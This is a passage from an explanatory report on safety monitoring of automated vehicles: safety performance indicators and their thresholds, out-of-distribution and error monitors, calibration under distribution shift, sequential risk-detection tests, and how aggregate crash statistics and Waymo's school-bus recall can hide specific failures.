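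Engineers don't agree on how to make these calculations. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a rival method that uses probabilities. The 40% above is also a guess, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) instead lets engineers express belief in phrases such as "very high", which better reflect how rough the judgements are. Engineers can also make that belief depend on the current value of an indicator. Diemert notes that little is known about whether practitioners use any of the existing methods.

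### Linking proofs to the argument

Software updates can also invalidate evidence, and engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this maintenance for evidence from formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every possible behaviour of a model of the system.

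The example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A simple controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. One tool checks the controller's logic, including whether it can ever get stuck. Another tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer changes and saves the list of properties to check, the software reruns PRISM and rebuilds the GSN argument from the results.

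In the full design, monitors would also reopen a claim during operation if confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers would then repeat the proof, run new simulations or review the claim by hand, depending on the effort and the danger. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before release. Engineers still have to link the results of the logic checks to the argument by hand.

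Automatic rebuilding keeps the argument consistent with the model, but the model may not match the robot. If the robot enters forbidden zones more often than the engineers assumed, the probability PRISM recalculates will be wrong. The proofs cover the simple controller, not a learned component. A proof that the robot always stops at critical radiation doesn't establish that stopping there is wise, because someone may then have to enter the area to retrieve it.

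### Who sets the thresholds

Since an SPI's threshold comes from the company's own safety case, the company can choose one it expects to meet. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report by the research company TRL for the UK government, proposes that public bodies set the thresholds instead. The regulator for vehicles in use would develop the targets and thresholds, the authority that approves vehicles would be accountable for them, and the manufacturer would only be consulted. The manufacturer would still be accountable for collecting the data, and under TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, the operator's safety case would include the operator's monitoring duties.

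The San Francisco County Transportation Authority proposes a similar approach in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. The framework sets out five stages, from tests with a safety driver to a full driverless service. To move up a stage, a company would have to meet standards on measures such as collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews.

A regulator can set a limit on collisions fairly easily, because it can compare the cars with human drivers. It has no such reference for the share of closures that are in a company's feed. Perren and colleagues find it very hard to set a threshold on a leading indicator that separates acceptable from unacceptable driving. Hard braking, for example, may mean that a car noticed a danger late, or that it responded well to somebody else's mistake. They suggest separate thresholds for each type of vehicle and ODD, much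 as CUBICS separates weather and time of day. It would be sensible for regulators to set the limits on harm and for companies to derive the technical thresholds from them, as in the cone table, and publish the calculation.

### Measuring misses when nobody knows the truth

In the simulator, Herd and Heinemann's monitor has the position of every cone. On a real road, the car's records omit any closure it doesn't detect, so a detector that misses more closures can seem to have encountered fewer.

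The company can identify some of the cars' errors afterwards. A car that misses a cone at 80 m may detect it at 20 m, and software can then mark the earlier frames as misses. Staff can also review a random sample of recordings. Perren and colleagues recommend combining the cars' data with police reports, incident investigations and reports from the public, because vehicles can't detect some dangerous events themselves.

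The company can also check the detector against the feed of planned closures, as in the third row of the cone table. The cars in the example pass about 3,300 of these closures a month, usually in the next lane. The company knows that the cones should be there, so it can count how often the detector misses them. If the true miss rate is one in 1,000, it will find about three misses a month. But planned closures probably have better signs and more cones than closures that a crew set up an hour ago, so the measured miss rate is likely to be lower than the rate across all closures. The company also has to check that the work went ahead, or it will count cancelled closures as misses.

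### Failures that no claim covers

An SPI can only test a claim in the safety case. The risk calculation for the cones, for example, left out errors in the planning software. If the safety case also omits these errors, every SPI for the feed and the detector can stay within its threshold while cars drive into closed lanes. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even while its SPI is within the threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI.

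Broad indicators give some protection against such gaps. An indicator that counts entries into closed lanes includes each entry whether the detector, the planner or a wrong map caused it. Koopman and Kane regard finding such surprises as the main reason for having SPIs, since engineers learn from a violation that they had missed something. Engineers can also use methods such as STPA to add claims about the planner before release. The company will still learn about some causes only after a dangerous event, which may be worse than an entry into an empty lane.

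Ratiu and colleagues list eleven ways the whole approach could fail, including warnings that come too late and violations whose cause nobody can find. They propose eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures. One counts losses that came without warning from any lower-level SPI. Another checks whether new violations arrive faster than staff can analyse them.

A further meta-SPI checks whether violations continue after the company has restricted operations. If they do, the company has to restrict operations further and may have to ground the fleet. This meta-SPI fits the case of Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested the meta-SPIs, and the one for unforeseen losses works only after a loss has occurred.

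### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

Perren and colleagues reported in 2022 that the correlation between leading SPIs and risk had yet to be established, and that nobody could know it before the vehicles were in use. They chose their candidates, which include hard braking, short gaps and traffic violations, partly because these are associated with collisions in human driving. The association may differ for an automated car, which might follow other cars closely without much danger because it reacts quickly, or keep a perfect distance until it fails to detect something.

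Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the car hands back control, are the most common leading measure. Traffic Technology Today reports that people have relied on them too much because they had little other data. The number of disengagements depends on how cautious the safety drivers are, so a company could lower it by telling them to wait longer before taking over.

Later work hasn't filled this gap. Denney and Pai use invented figures, Herd and Heinemann's simulations don't measure accidents, and Ratiu and colleagues list the predictive power of leading SPIs as a challenge. Collisions are also too rare to test that power quickly. For example, 100 low-speed vehicles would have to drive continuously for almost 35 years without a death to show that they match the fatality rate on British urban roads.

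Supporters can reply that many SPIs don't need to predict accidents. If the feed includes only half of all closures, the company's calculation is wrong, and it should act without waiting to see how many collisions follow. This reply is convincing where the argument connects the indicator to harm step by step, as it does for the feed, but less so for hard braking, where the connection is only a plausible guess.

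UL 4600 highly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later data from lagging ones, and adjusting the leading indicators to fit. Before it has any serious collisions, the company could start by checking whether regions where the detector misses more cones also have more entries into closed lanes. With about ten entries a year, this check would need several years of data or data from other companies. Perren and colleagues suggest using minor collisions in a similar way to estimate how often serious ones will happen. Each major software release could change these relationships, and the company would then have to collect the evidence again.

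## Do monitors give warning when conditions change?

A speed limit works the same way whether or not its designers foresaw the current weather, but a confidence value or a calculated risk depends on past data. Engineers who rely on such values and engineers who would only limit the learned component therefore disagree most when operating conditions differ from the calibration data.

Suppose a road authority replaces its cones with low grey barriers. Engineers who rely on confidence values and calculated risk expect the detector's confidence to fall, or a check for unfamiliar inputs to raise an alarm, so that the car slows down before it reaches the barriers. Engineers who would only limit the component expect the output "lane clear, 0.99", a low calculated risk and no alarm, because none of the data behind these values included grey barriers. They would rely on a simple guard, as in the Simplex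 design, to keep the car safe.

### Calibration gets worse as shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of the first prediction. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. For each of the 80 combinations, they measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its share of correct answers.

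They compared several ways of producing the confidence values. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, chosen so that the scores match the observed frequencies on clean pictures. Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the scores. An ensemble averages the scores of ten networks trained from different random starting points. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in percentage points:

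| Method | Gap at the 25th percentile of versions | Median gap | Gap at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted scores | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on clean pictures did not predict it on distorted ones. Temperature scaling was nearly as good as an ensemble at the median, but its average gap was at least 18 points in a quarter of the versions. If all of that gap is overconfidence, a prediction scored at 0.95 is typically right about 77% of the time. On a set of advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration under shift slightly worse than leaving the scores alone.

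The methods did worse on completely unfamiliar inputs. Most gave confident answers to kinds of pictures they had not been trained on. In a test that mixed 10 familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones, even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence score of at least 0.9 were correct.

This only partly supports the people who expect "lane clear, 0.99". On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the ensemble's gap was at most 5.3 points in three-quarters of the distorted versions, which is good enough for deciding when to slow down. Ovadia and colleagues also calibrated only on clean data, whereas an uncertainty wrapper with separate calibration cases for rain doesn't have to extrapolate when it rains. The wrapper still has to extrapolate for grey barriers, because its decision tree has no question about them.

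### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that engineers should design and judge monitors by the errors they catch, rather than by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Their reason is that unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones a network gets wrong.

Brightening test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4 reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, respectively. Nobody can say at which factor the images become unfamiliar. If they become unfamiliar at a factor of 2, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject four correct outputs for every wrong one at that brightness.

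Guérin and colleagues then simulated such a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the original data. They paired each of three image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and tested two networks on every pairing. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had never learned, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It caught a smaller share when the images were altered versions of familiar ones or deliberate attacks on the network.

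The share on a real road could be far lower, because most inputs there are familiar. Suppose 200 of 10,000 "lane clear" outputs come from unfamiliar scenes and 20 of those are wrong. The other 9,800 come from familiar scenes, and 80 of those are wrong. A detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and only 1% of familiar ones would produce roughly these results:

| | Wrong output | Correct output |
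|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 268 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,632 |

The detector is excellent at recognising unfamiliar scenes, yet it misses 80% of the errors. If half the scenes were unfamiliar, and the error rates for familiar and unfamiliar scenes stayed the same, it would catch about 88% of the errors but flag nearly half of all outputs. A catch rate measured on a test set with many unfamiliar scenes is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the detector would catch in ordinary motorway driving.

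The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. They also found an easy way to improve monitors that learn from the training data what normal inputs look like. Leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little or no increase in false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitors' thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones.

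### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied this standard to an aviation task. A small neural network finds the runway in images from a landing approach and draws a box around it. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Under a strict criterion, which required the box to overlap the true one by at least 70%, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

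They added three monitors:

- The operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the designers specified, for example whether it is rolling by more than 10 degrees.
- The appearance monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
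- The internal monitor rejects an output if the values in the network's last layer fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images, which convert into these rates:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
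| Appearance | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

These are poor results. The first two monitors did about as well as rejecting one image in five at random, which would miss 80% of the errors and reject 20% of the correct outputs. The internal monitor did better than chance, but adding the other two to it reduced the error rate among accepted outputs by less than half a percentage point. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because together they catch nearly the sum of what each catches alone, but independent random rejections would add up in much the same way. Their claim that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use is more convincing.

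In fairness to the operating-domain monitor, an aircraft outside its approved approach shouldn't be relying on the network even if the network happens to be right. And the appearance monitor's job is to notice changed conditions, so the researchers also tested it and the internal monitor on artificially degraded copies of the images. Five of the sixteen conditions show the range of results:

| Images | Wrong outputs | Appearance monitor: errors missed / correct outputs rejected | Internal monitor: errors missed / correct outputs rejected |
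|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% / 19% | 80% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 63% / 41% | 79% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% / 94% | 73% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% / 22% | 84% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% / 100% | 94% / 46% |

In heavy fog and noise, the appearance monitor catches nearly all the errors by rejecting nearly all the images. The jump from rejecting 19% of images to rejecting 95% clearly warns that conditions have changed, though the monitor can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Dario and colleagues consider this many rejections acceptable because they expect such conditions to be rare. That may be true of camera noise, but fog isn't rare at many airports.

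The frosted blur is more worrying. It nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the appearance monitor still rejected 19% of the images, so a pilot watching that monitor would have seen no sign of trouble. The internal monitor's rejection rate rose from 11% to 17%, a faint signal. In heavy noise, however, when four in five outputs were wrong, the internal monitor accepted 94% of the wrong ones. The noise apparently disrupted the network in ways that still produced normal-looking internal values.

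The runway study tested one small network with deliberately simple monitors on synthetic images, and better monitors exist. For example, the failure detector in *SAFE* did clearly better than chance on robot tasks left out of its training. But the runway results show why an overall score isn't enough, because the same monitor detected one kind of blur almost perfectly and failed to detect another.

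Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggests predicting safety violations rather than errors, because not every error is dangerous. If a car mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stops, nobody is worse off. Sharifi trained networks to use the learned component's outputs and the surrounding conditions to forecast violations of a safety requirement, such as an aircraft straying too far from the taxiway's centreline. In simulated taxiing and driving, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations best, with acceptable demands on memory and computing time. This approach works even for a bought-in component whose training data and internal values the system's maker can't see, and it is meant to give a warning early enough to act on. But the forecaster also learns from data, so a new kind of barrier could mislead it as easily as it could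 mislead the detector.

### Detecting a rise in risk from a few checks

A company can find out whether its detector has become worse by checking a sample of outputs and testing whether the error rate has risen. It doesn't have to recognise every wrong output. But repeating an ordinary test increases the chance of a false alarm. The safety performance indicators (SPIs) for the cones had up to a 2% chance of a false violation in each period. Over five years, an SPI tested monthly would have up to a 70% chance of at least one false violation.

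Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a sequential test that people can look at as often as they like. It also ignores harmless changes, such as cones in a new colour that the detector still finds. The test has three steps:

1. Before release, the engineers check a sample of outputs and calculate an upper limit for the normal error rate.
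2. After release, they keep checking outputs. Each time, they update the average error rate since release and a lower limit for it. They make the margin wide enough for the limit to be right at every moment, with a stated probability.
3. They raise an alarm if the lower limit from step 2 exceeds the upper limit from step 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

If nothing harmful has happened, an alarm can go off only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. So if the first has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% over the whole life of the system.

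The method needs a lot of data when errors are rare. With 10,000 checked outputs and a 5% chance that the limit is wrong, the simplest formula for the first limit adds 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate. That is tolerable for a network that is wrong 5% of the time, but it is twelve times the cone detector's miss rate of one in 1,000. Tighter formulas add less, but the sample still has to contain some misses.

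A long good record also delays the alarm. Suppose a detector's error rate is 5% for 200 weeks and then rises to 15%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average error rate since release takes another 200 weeks to reach 10%, so a correct alarm can't come before then. Other sequential methods test for a rise at a single moment, which suits sudden changes better. Engineers could also restart the average after every software release, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm.

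### Adding synthetic labels

People have to check the sampled outputs, which takes time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of checks by letting another model label most of the outputs. These synthetic labels may be wrong, so the method uses the true labels to correct them:

estimated error rate = synthetic rate on unchecked outputs + (true rate on checked outputs − synthetic rate on checked outputs)

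Suppose a large model, too slow to run in a car, reviews 10,000 recordings and flags the cone detector as wrong in 3% of them. Staff review another 500 and find 25 errors, or 5%. The large model flagged 20 of those 500, or 4%, because it missed 7 real errors and flagged 2 false ones. The detector's estimated error rate is then 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%.

The correction is more stable than the staff's figure because it depends only on the nine recordings where staff and model disagreed. The standard error falls from about 1.0 percentage point with the 500 checks alone to about 0.6, which would take some 1,200 checks without the model. Zhang and colleagues use the new estimate in the sequential test instead of the simple average. They also adjust the weight of the synthetic labels according to how well those labels have recently matched the true ones.

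In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to the images given to a classifier. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method, which used both kinds of data, raised the alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the period tested. In a second experiment, harder questions made a language model less accurate. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

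The synthetic labels cut the delay by 20% in one case and 12% in the other, which is useful but modest. Better labelling models gave faster alarms. The tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a company that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. Zhang and colleagues mention robotics only as future work.

The methods that use some true labels guarantee the limit on false alarms however bad the synthetic labels are and however conditions change. This guarantee is called assumption-free, but it depends on how the company collects its data. At every step, some outputs must have true labels, and the checked and unchecked outputs must be random samples from the same conditions. If cars upload only the recordings in which something odd happened, or if staff skip the dark ones, the guarantee no longer applies. The method without true labels avoids manual checks, but its guarantee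 needs assumptions about the labelling model's errors that are hard to verify.

The monitor also isn't generally guaranteed to raise an alarm within a given time. If neither the detector nor the labelling model recognises grey barriers, the synthetic labels won't show those misses, and only the staff's checks can reveal them. An alarm raised after hundreds of steps comes too late to help the first car that reaches the barriers, though the company can still use it to restrict its fleet.

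### Hard conditions or a degraded system

The right response to an alarm depends on what caused the drop in performance. *Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes two kinds of cause. The conditions may be hard, as in heavy rain, and then the car should slow down until they improve. Or the system itself may have degraded. A scratched lens needs replacing, and a detector that has never learned to recognise a new type of vehicle needs retraining. Slowing down also reduces the danger from a degraded system, but does not fix it.

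Two changes can also cancel each other out. If a lens gets scratched just as the weather improves in spring, the detection rate may stay the same until the autumn rain. A monitor that tracks only the error rate would show nothing wrong for months.

Borth and colleagues use a Bayesian network to compare the detection rate with the rate expected in the current conditions. Suppose there is heavy rain on 10% of days and 2% of cars have a scratched lens. A car's detection rate is unusually low on 1% of days with neither problem, 60% of days with one of them and 90% of days with both. If the company knows only that a car's rate was low today, the chance of a scratched lens is 16%. If it also knows that the day was dry, the chance is 55%, and a mechanic should look at the camera. If it knows instead that there was heavy rain, the chance is only 3%, because the rain explains the low rate.

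TNO's network does this for a camera that detects pedestrians, and includes measurements from inside the system, such as image contrast and noise. In one example, the detection rate is too low although the rain is within the operational design domain (ODD) and an inspection has ruled out deep scratches. The network calculates that more than 53% of the input is too noisy relative to its signal, which suggests a problem with the lens or the image processing. In another example, the image is good enough but detection still fails, so the fault is in the learned detector.

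The internal measurements make this approach promising. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source of a risk, and contrast and noise readings give engineers more evidence. Comparing cars also helps, since cars in the same rain should all get worse together, while a scratched lens affects only one.

The model can also be used to predict future performance. Because scratches on a lens are permanent, engineers can estimate how scratched it will be in October, enter the usual autumn weather and calculate whether the car will still detect pedestrians well enough. That would let them replace only the cameras that need it, and do so in time.

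So far the evidence consists of worked examples based on simulated data. Borth and colleagues don't report how often the diagnosis is right. The diagnosis also depends on correct expectations, which come from experiments with one version of the detector, so the experiments have to be repeated after a software update. If a cause is missing from the network, such as a new kind of glare, its effects will be attributed to something else.

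### Which warnings to expect

People who rely on confidence values have the better case when the mix of known conditions changes. For example, if more roadworks move to the night, an error bound calibrated separately for night-time still holds, and counting night-time closures reveals the change. This argument rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, but it is sound as long as the new night-time closures resemble the old ones.

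Large changes in how images look, such as those caused by heavy fog or a noisy camera, are also fairly easy to detect. An alarm for such a change is a reason for the car to slow down or stop, since the monitor can't identify which outputs are still right.

The evidence supports limiting the learned component when degradation is subtle or objects are of a new kind. Confidence values were too high in just these cases, and the runway monitors missed most of the errors under frosted blur. A company should limit speed to what a simple guard can handle, and use random checks and a sequential test to find out within weeks or months whether the fleet has got worse. TNO's approach to gradual wear is sensible but unproven.

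An experiment on real roads could answer many of the remaining questions. A company would set up its detector, monitors and thresholds using data from one region and season, then test them without changing them in another region through the winter, with safety drivers in the cars. Staff who couldn't see the monitors' outputs would label a random sample of recordings and every closed lane. The company would publish missed errors and false alarms separately for each kind of change in conditions, including changes it made deliberately by scratching lenses and using new barriers. It would also calculate how often a car with only a simple guard and a lower speed limit would have entered a closed lane, and how much time it would have lost.

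Measuring a missed-error rate to within 10 percentage points requires a sample of about 100 errors. At one miss in 1,000 closures, the example fleet would need two years to collect that many, even with all conditions combined, so several companies would probably have to pool their data.

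## Can a good safety record hide a specific risk?

In the two years a company waits for its detector to miss 100 closures, its cars drive 200 million km, nearly all of it without incident. Some people would judge the cars by that record and call them safer than human drivers if they injure fewer people per kilometre, whatever mistakes turn up on video. Others reply that the cars can fail badly in one situation and still have an excellent overall record, because that situation makes up so little of their driving.

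Judging safety by outcomes has an advantage over using monitors and indicators because an injury counts whatever caused it, so the record can't omit a hazard the way a bow-tie diagram can. Judging by outcomes also discourages a company from spending all its effort on one alarming kind of event while ordinary crashes at junctions hurt more people. But serious harm is rare, so measuring it takes a lot of driving.

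### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is very close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). For US drivers they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at the usual 95% level that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Any death raises the requirement, even if another driver caused it, because the human rate also includes every death:

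| Deaths so far | Miles needed to support a rate of 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles in the first row. Herd and colleagues cite the RAND paper for the view that proving safety by mileage is impractical. That view was fair for a test fleet, but it is less true of a large taxi service. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo had driven over 100 million miles by that July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months.

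Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it should expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and has only a 22% chance of having none. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, although the company keeps changing the software. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a release dated 20 August 2025, just after the fleet had passed 100 million miles, so those miles could not have revealed it.

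### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can compare injury rates sooner. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo was claiming in December 2025 that it had 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a Waymo statement from that month that expresses the same pedestrian reduction as "twelve times fewer" injury crashes.

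Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 300 in 100 million miles, and a fleet with 80% fewer would have 60. The 95% range around a count of 60 is roughly 46 to 77, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 74% to 85%.

The human benchmark is harder to get right. To compare a fleet's crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers, both rates have to cover the same kinds of road and crash. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a benchmark that includes them makes a fleet that stays in town look worse than it is. Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, which makes them look safer than they are. But the human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a fleet that beats it may not beat a sober driver in a new car. Waymo describes its benchmarks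 as statistically comparable, according to The Straits Times.

In an outside check using federal data, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, so the accident count alone would wrongly suggest that the rate was rising. The analysis doesn't test the claim of 80% fewer injuries, which would require a separate estimate of the injury rate for human drivers.

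Even a perfect comparison covers only crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The crash counts against Waymo, although a careful human driver might have hit the child too. But if a car drives past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing and misses the child, crash statistics don't include it.

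### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a detector encounters 1,000 obstacles, 950 in clear weather and 50 in rain. It misses 1% of the obstacles in clear weather and 40% of those in rain, which comes to 9.5 misses in clear weather and 20 in rain. Its overall miss rate is therefore 2.95%, which is about three times the rate in clear weather but less than a tenth of the rate in rain, where about two-thirds of the misses occur.

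The pooled rate can also fall while the detector gets worse. Suppose that in the next year the company expands into drier cities:

| | Clear weather | Rain | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 950 encounters, 1% missed | 50 encounters, 40% missed | 2.95% |
| Second year | 1,980 encounters, 1.5% missed | 20 encounters, 50% missed | About 2% |

The detector has become worse in both kinds of weather, but the company could publish a chart showing its overall miss rate falling by a third. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A similar effect could be lowering Waymo's crash rate, since the company added freeways in 2025 and freeway miles tend to have fewer crashes. Waymo's driving may still have improved, but a single rate can't show how much of the drop comes from better driving and how much from easier roads.

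### A separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS*, the method that Herd and colleagues tested on street images, evaluates each situation separately. Engineers choose the conditions they expect to matter and list every combination. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The system counts successes and failures in each one, estimates the miss rate with the rule of succession, and uses Subjective Logic to calculate the uncertainty, which here is 2 / (encounters + 2). For the detector above, the estimated miss rate is 40% in rain, with an uncertainty of 0.04, and 1.1% in clear weather, with an uncertainty of 0.002.

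The system can't always identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance that it was raining when it missed an obstacle, it adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. To get an overall figure, it weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs. With the present weather, this gives about 3%, close to the pooled rate. If the company plans to move to a city where half the encounters are in rain, it can change the weights to match. The same data then predict a miss rate of about 21%, which can't be calculated from the pooled rate alone.

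In the first test, Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles in the eight situations, each with a failure rate they had chosen. CUBICS started with no information, and its estimates ended close to the true rate in every situation. The estimates for rare situations remained more uncertain, as they should. The test checked the arithmetic more than the idea, because the simulated system always knew which situation it was in and the failure rates never changed. Any method that counted each situation separately should have succeeded.

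In the test on street images from BDD100K, a public collection, pooling the results and weighting the separate estimates gave the same overall detection rate for people. The weighted rate had 21 times the uncertainty, but that was still only 0.0017. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would gain little from CUBICS, because its benefit is in the separate estimates, such as the very low detection rate for fog at dawn or dusk.

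As in ReSonAte, the rule of succession avoids extreme conclusions from tiny samples. The images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain count gives a detection rate of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which indicates that more images are needed. The engineers' starting assumption matters more when there are few images. For people in fog, changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raises the estimated detection rate from 22% to 28%, but on clear days the same change moves the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

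Separate estimates need far more data. A dozen yes-or-no conditions make 4,096 situations. Supporting a miss rate of one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures without a miss, so doing this for every situation would take over 12 million closures. The example fleet meets 50,000 a year, so it would need almost 250 years, even if the closures were spread evenly across the situations. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also acknowledge that CUBICS never discounts old observations, so results from last year's software would still count after an update, and that it treats missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing one right in front of the car.

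Breaking a safety record down by situation can't give a failure rate for a situation that nobody has listed. A list based on weather and time of day, for example, would not have separated out the problems with school buses, flooded roads or closed freeway lanes that led Waymo to recall its cars.

### School buses

In the first event that Waymo's field monitoring found, a minor one on 22 September 2025, the car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled update. The recall report that NHTSA published lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions.

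People outside Waymo had also noticed its cars passing school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car drove around the front of a bus, near children who were getting off, and then along the bus's whole left side. The Austin Independent School District in Texas later counted 19 times that Waymo cars had passed its school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school-bus times, as the district had requested.

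Five of the 19 passings happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. This alone is weak evidence that the correction had failed, because Waymo was installing it until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old software.

There is no such doubt about the date of an incident on 12 January 2026, which also had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus at about 7.55 a.m. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

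The new software may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and requested input. The danger to the children was the same as before, but only a broad indicator, such as a count of cars passing stopped buses, would include the event.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to check the correction. Most of the incidents happened after the correction, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

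Neither statement shows how well the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and up to a year passed between the correction and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the following twelve, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen by almost 80%. The incidents after the correction do show that it didn't solve the whole problem.

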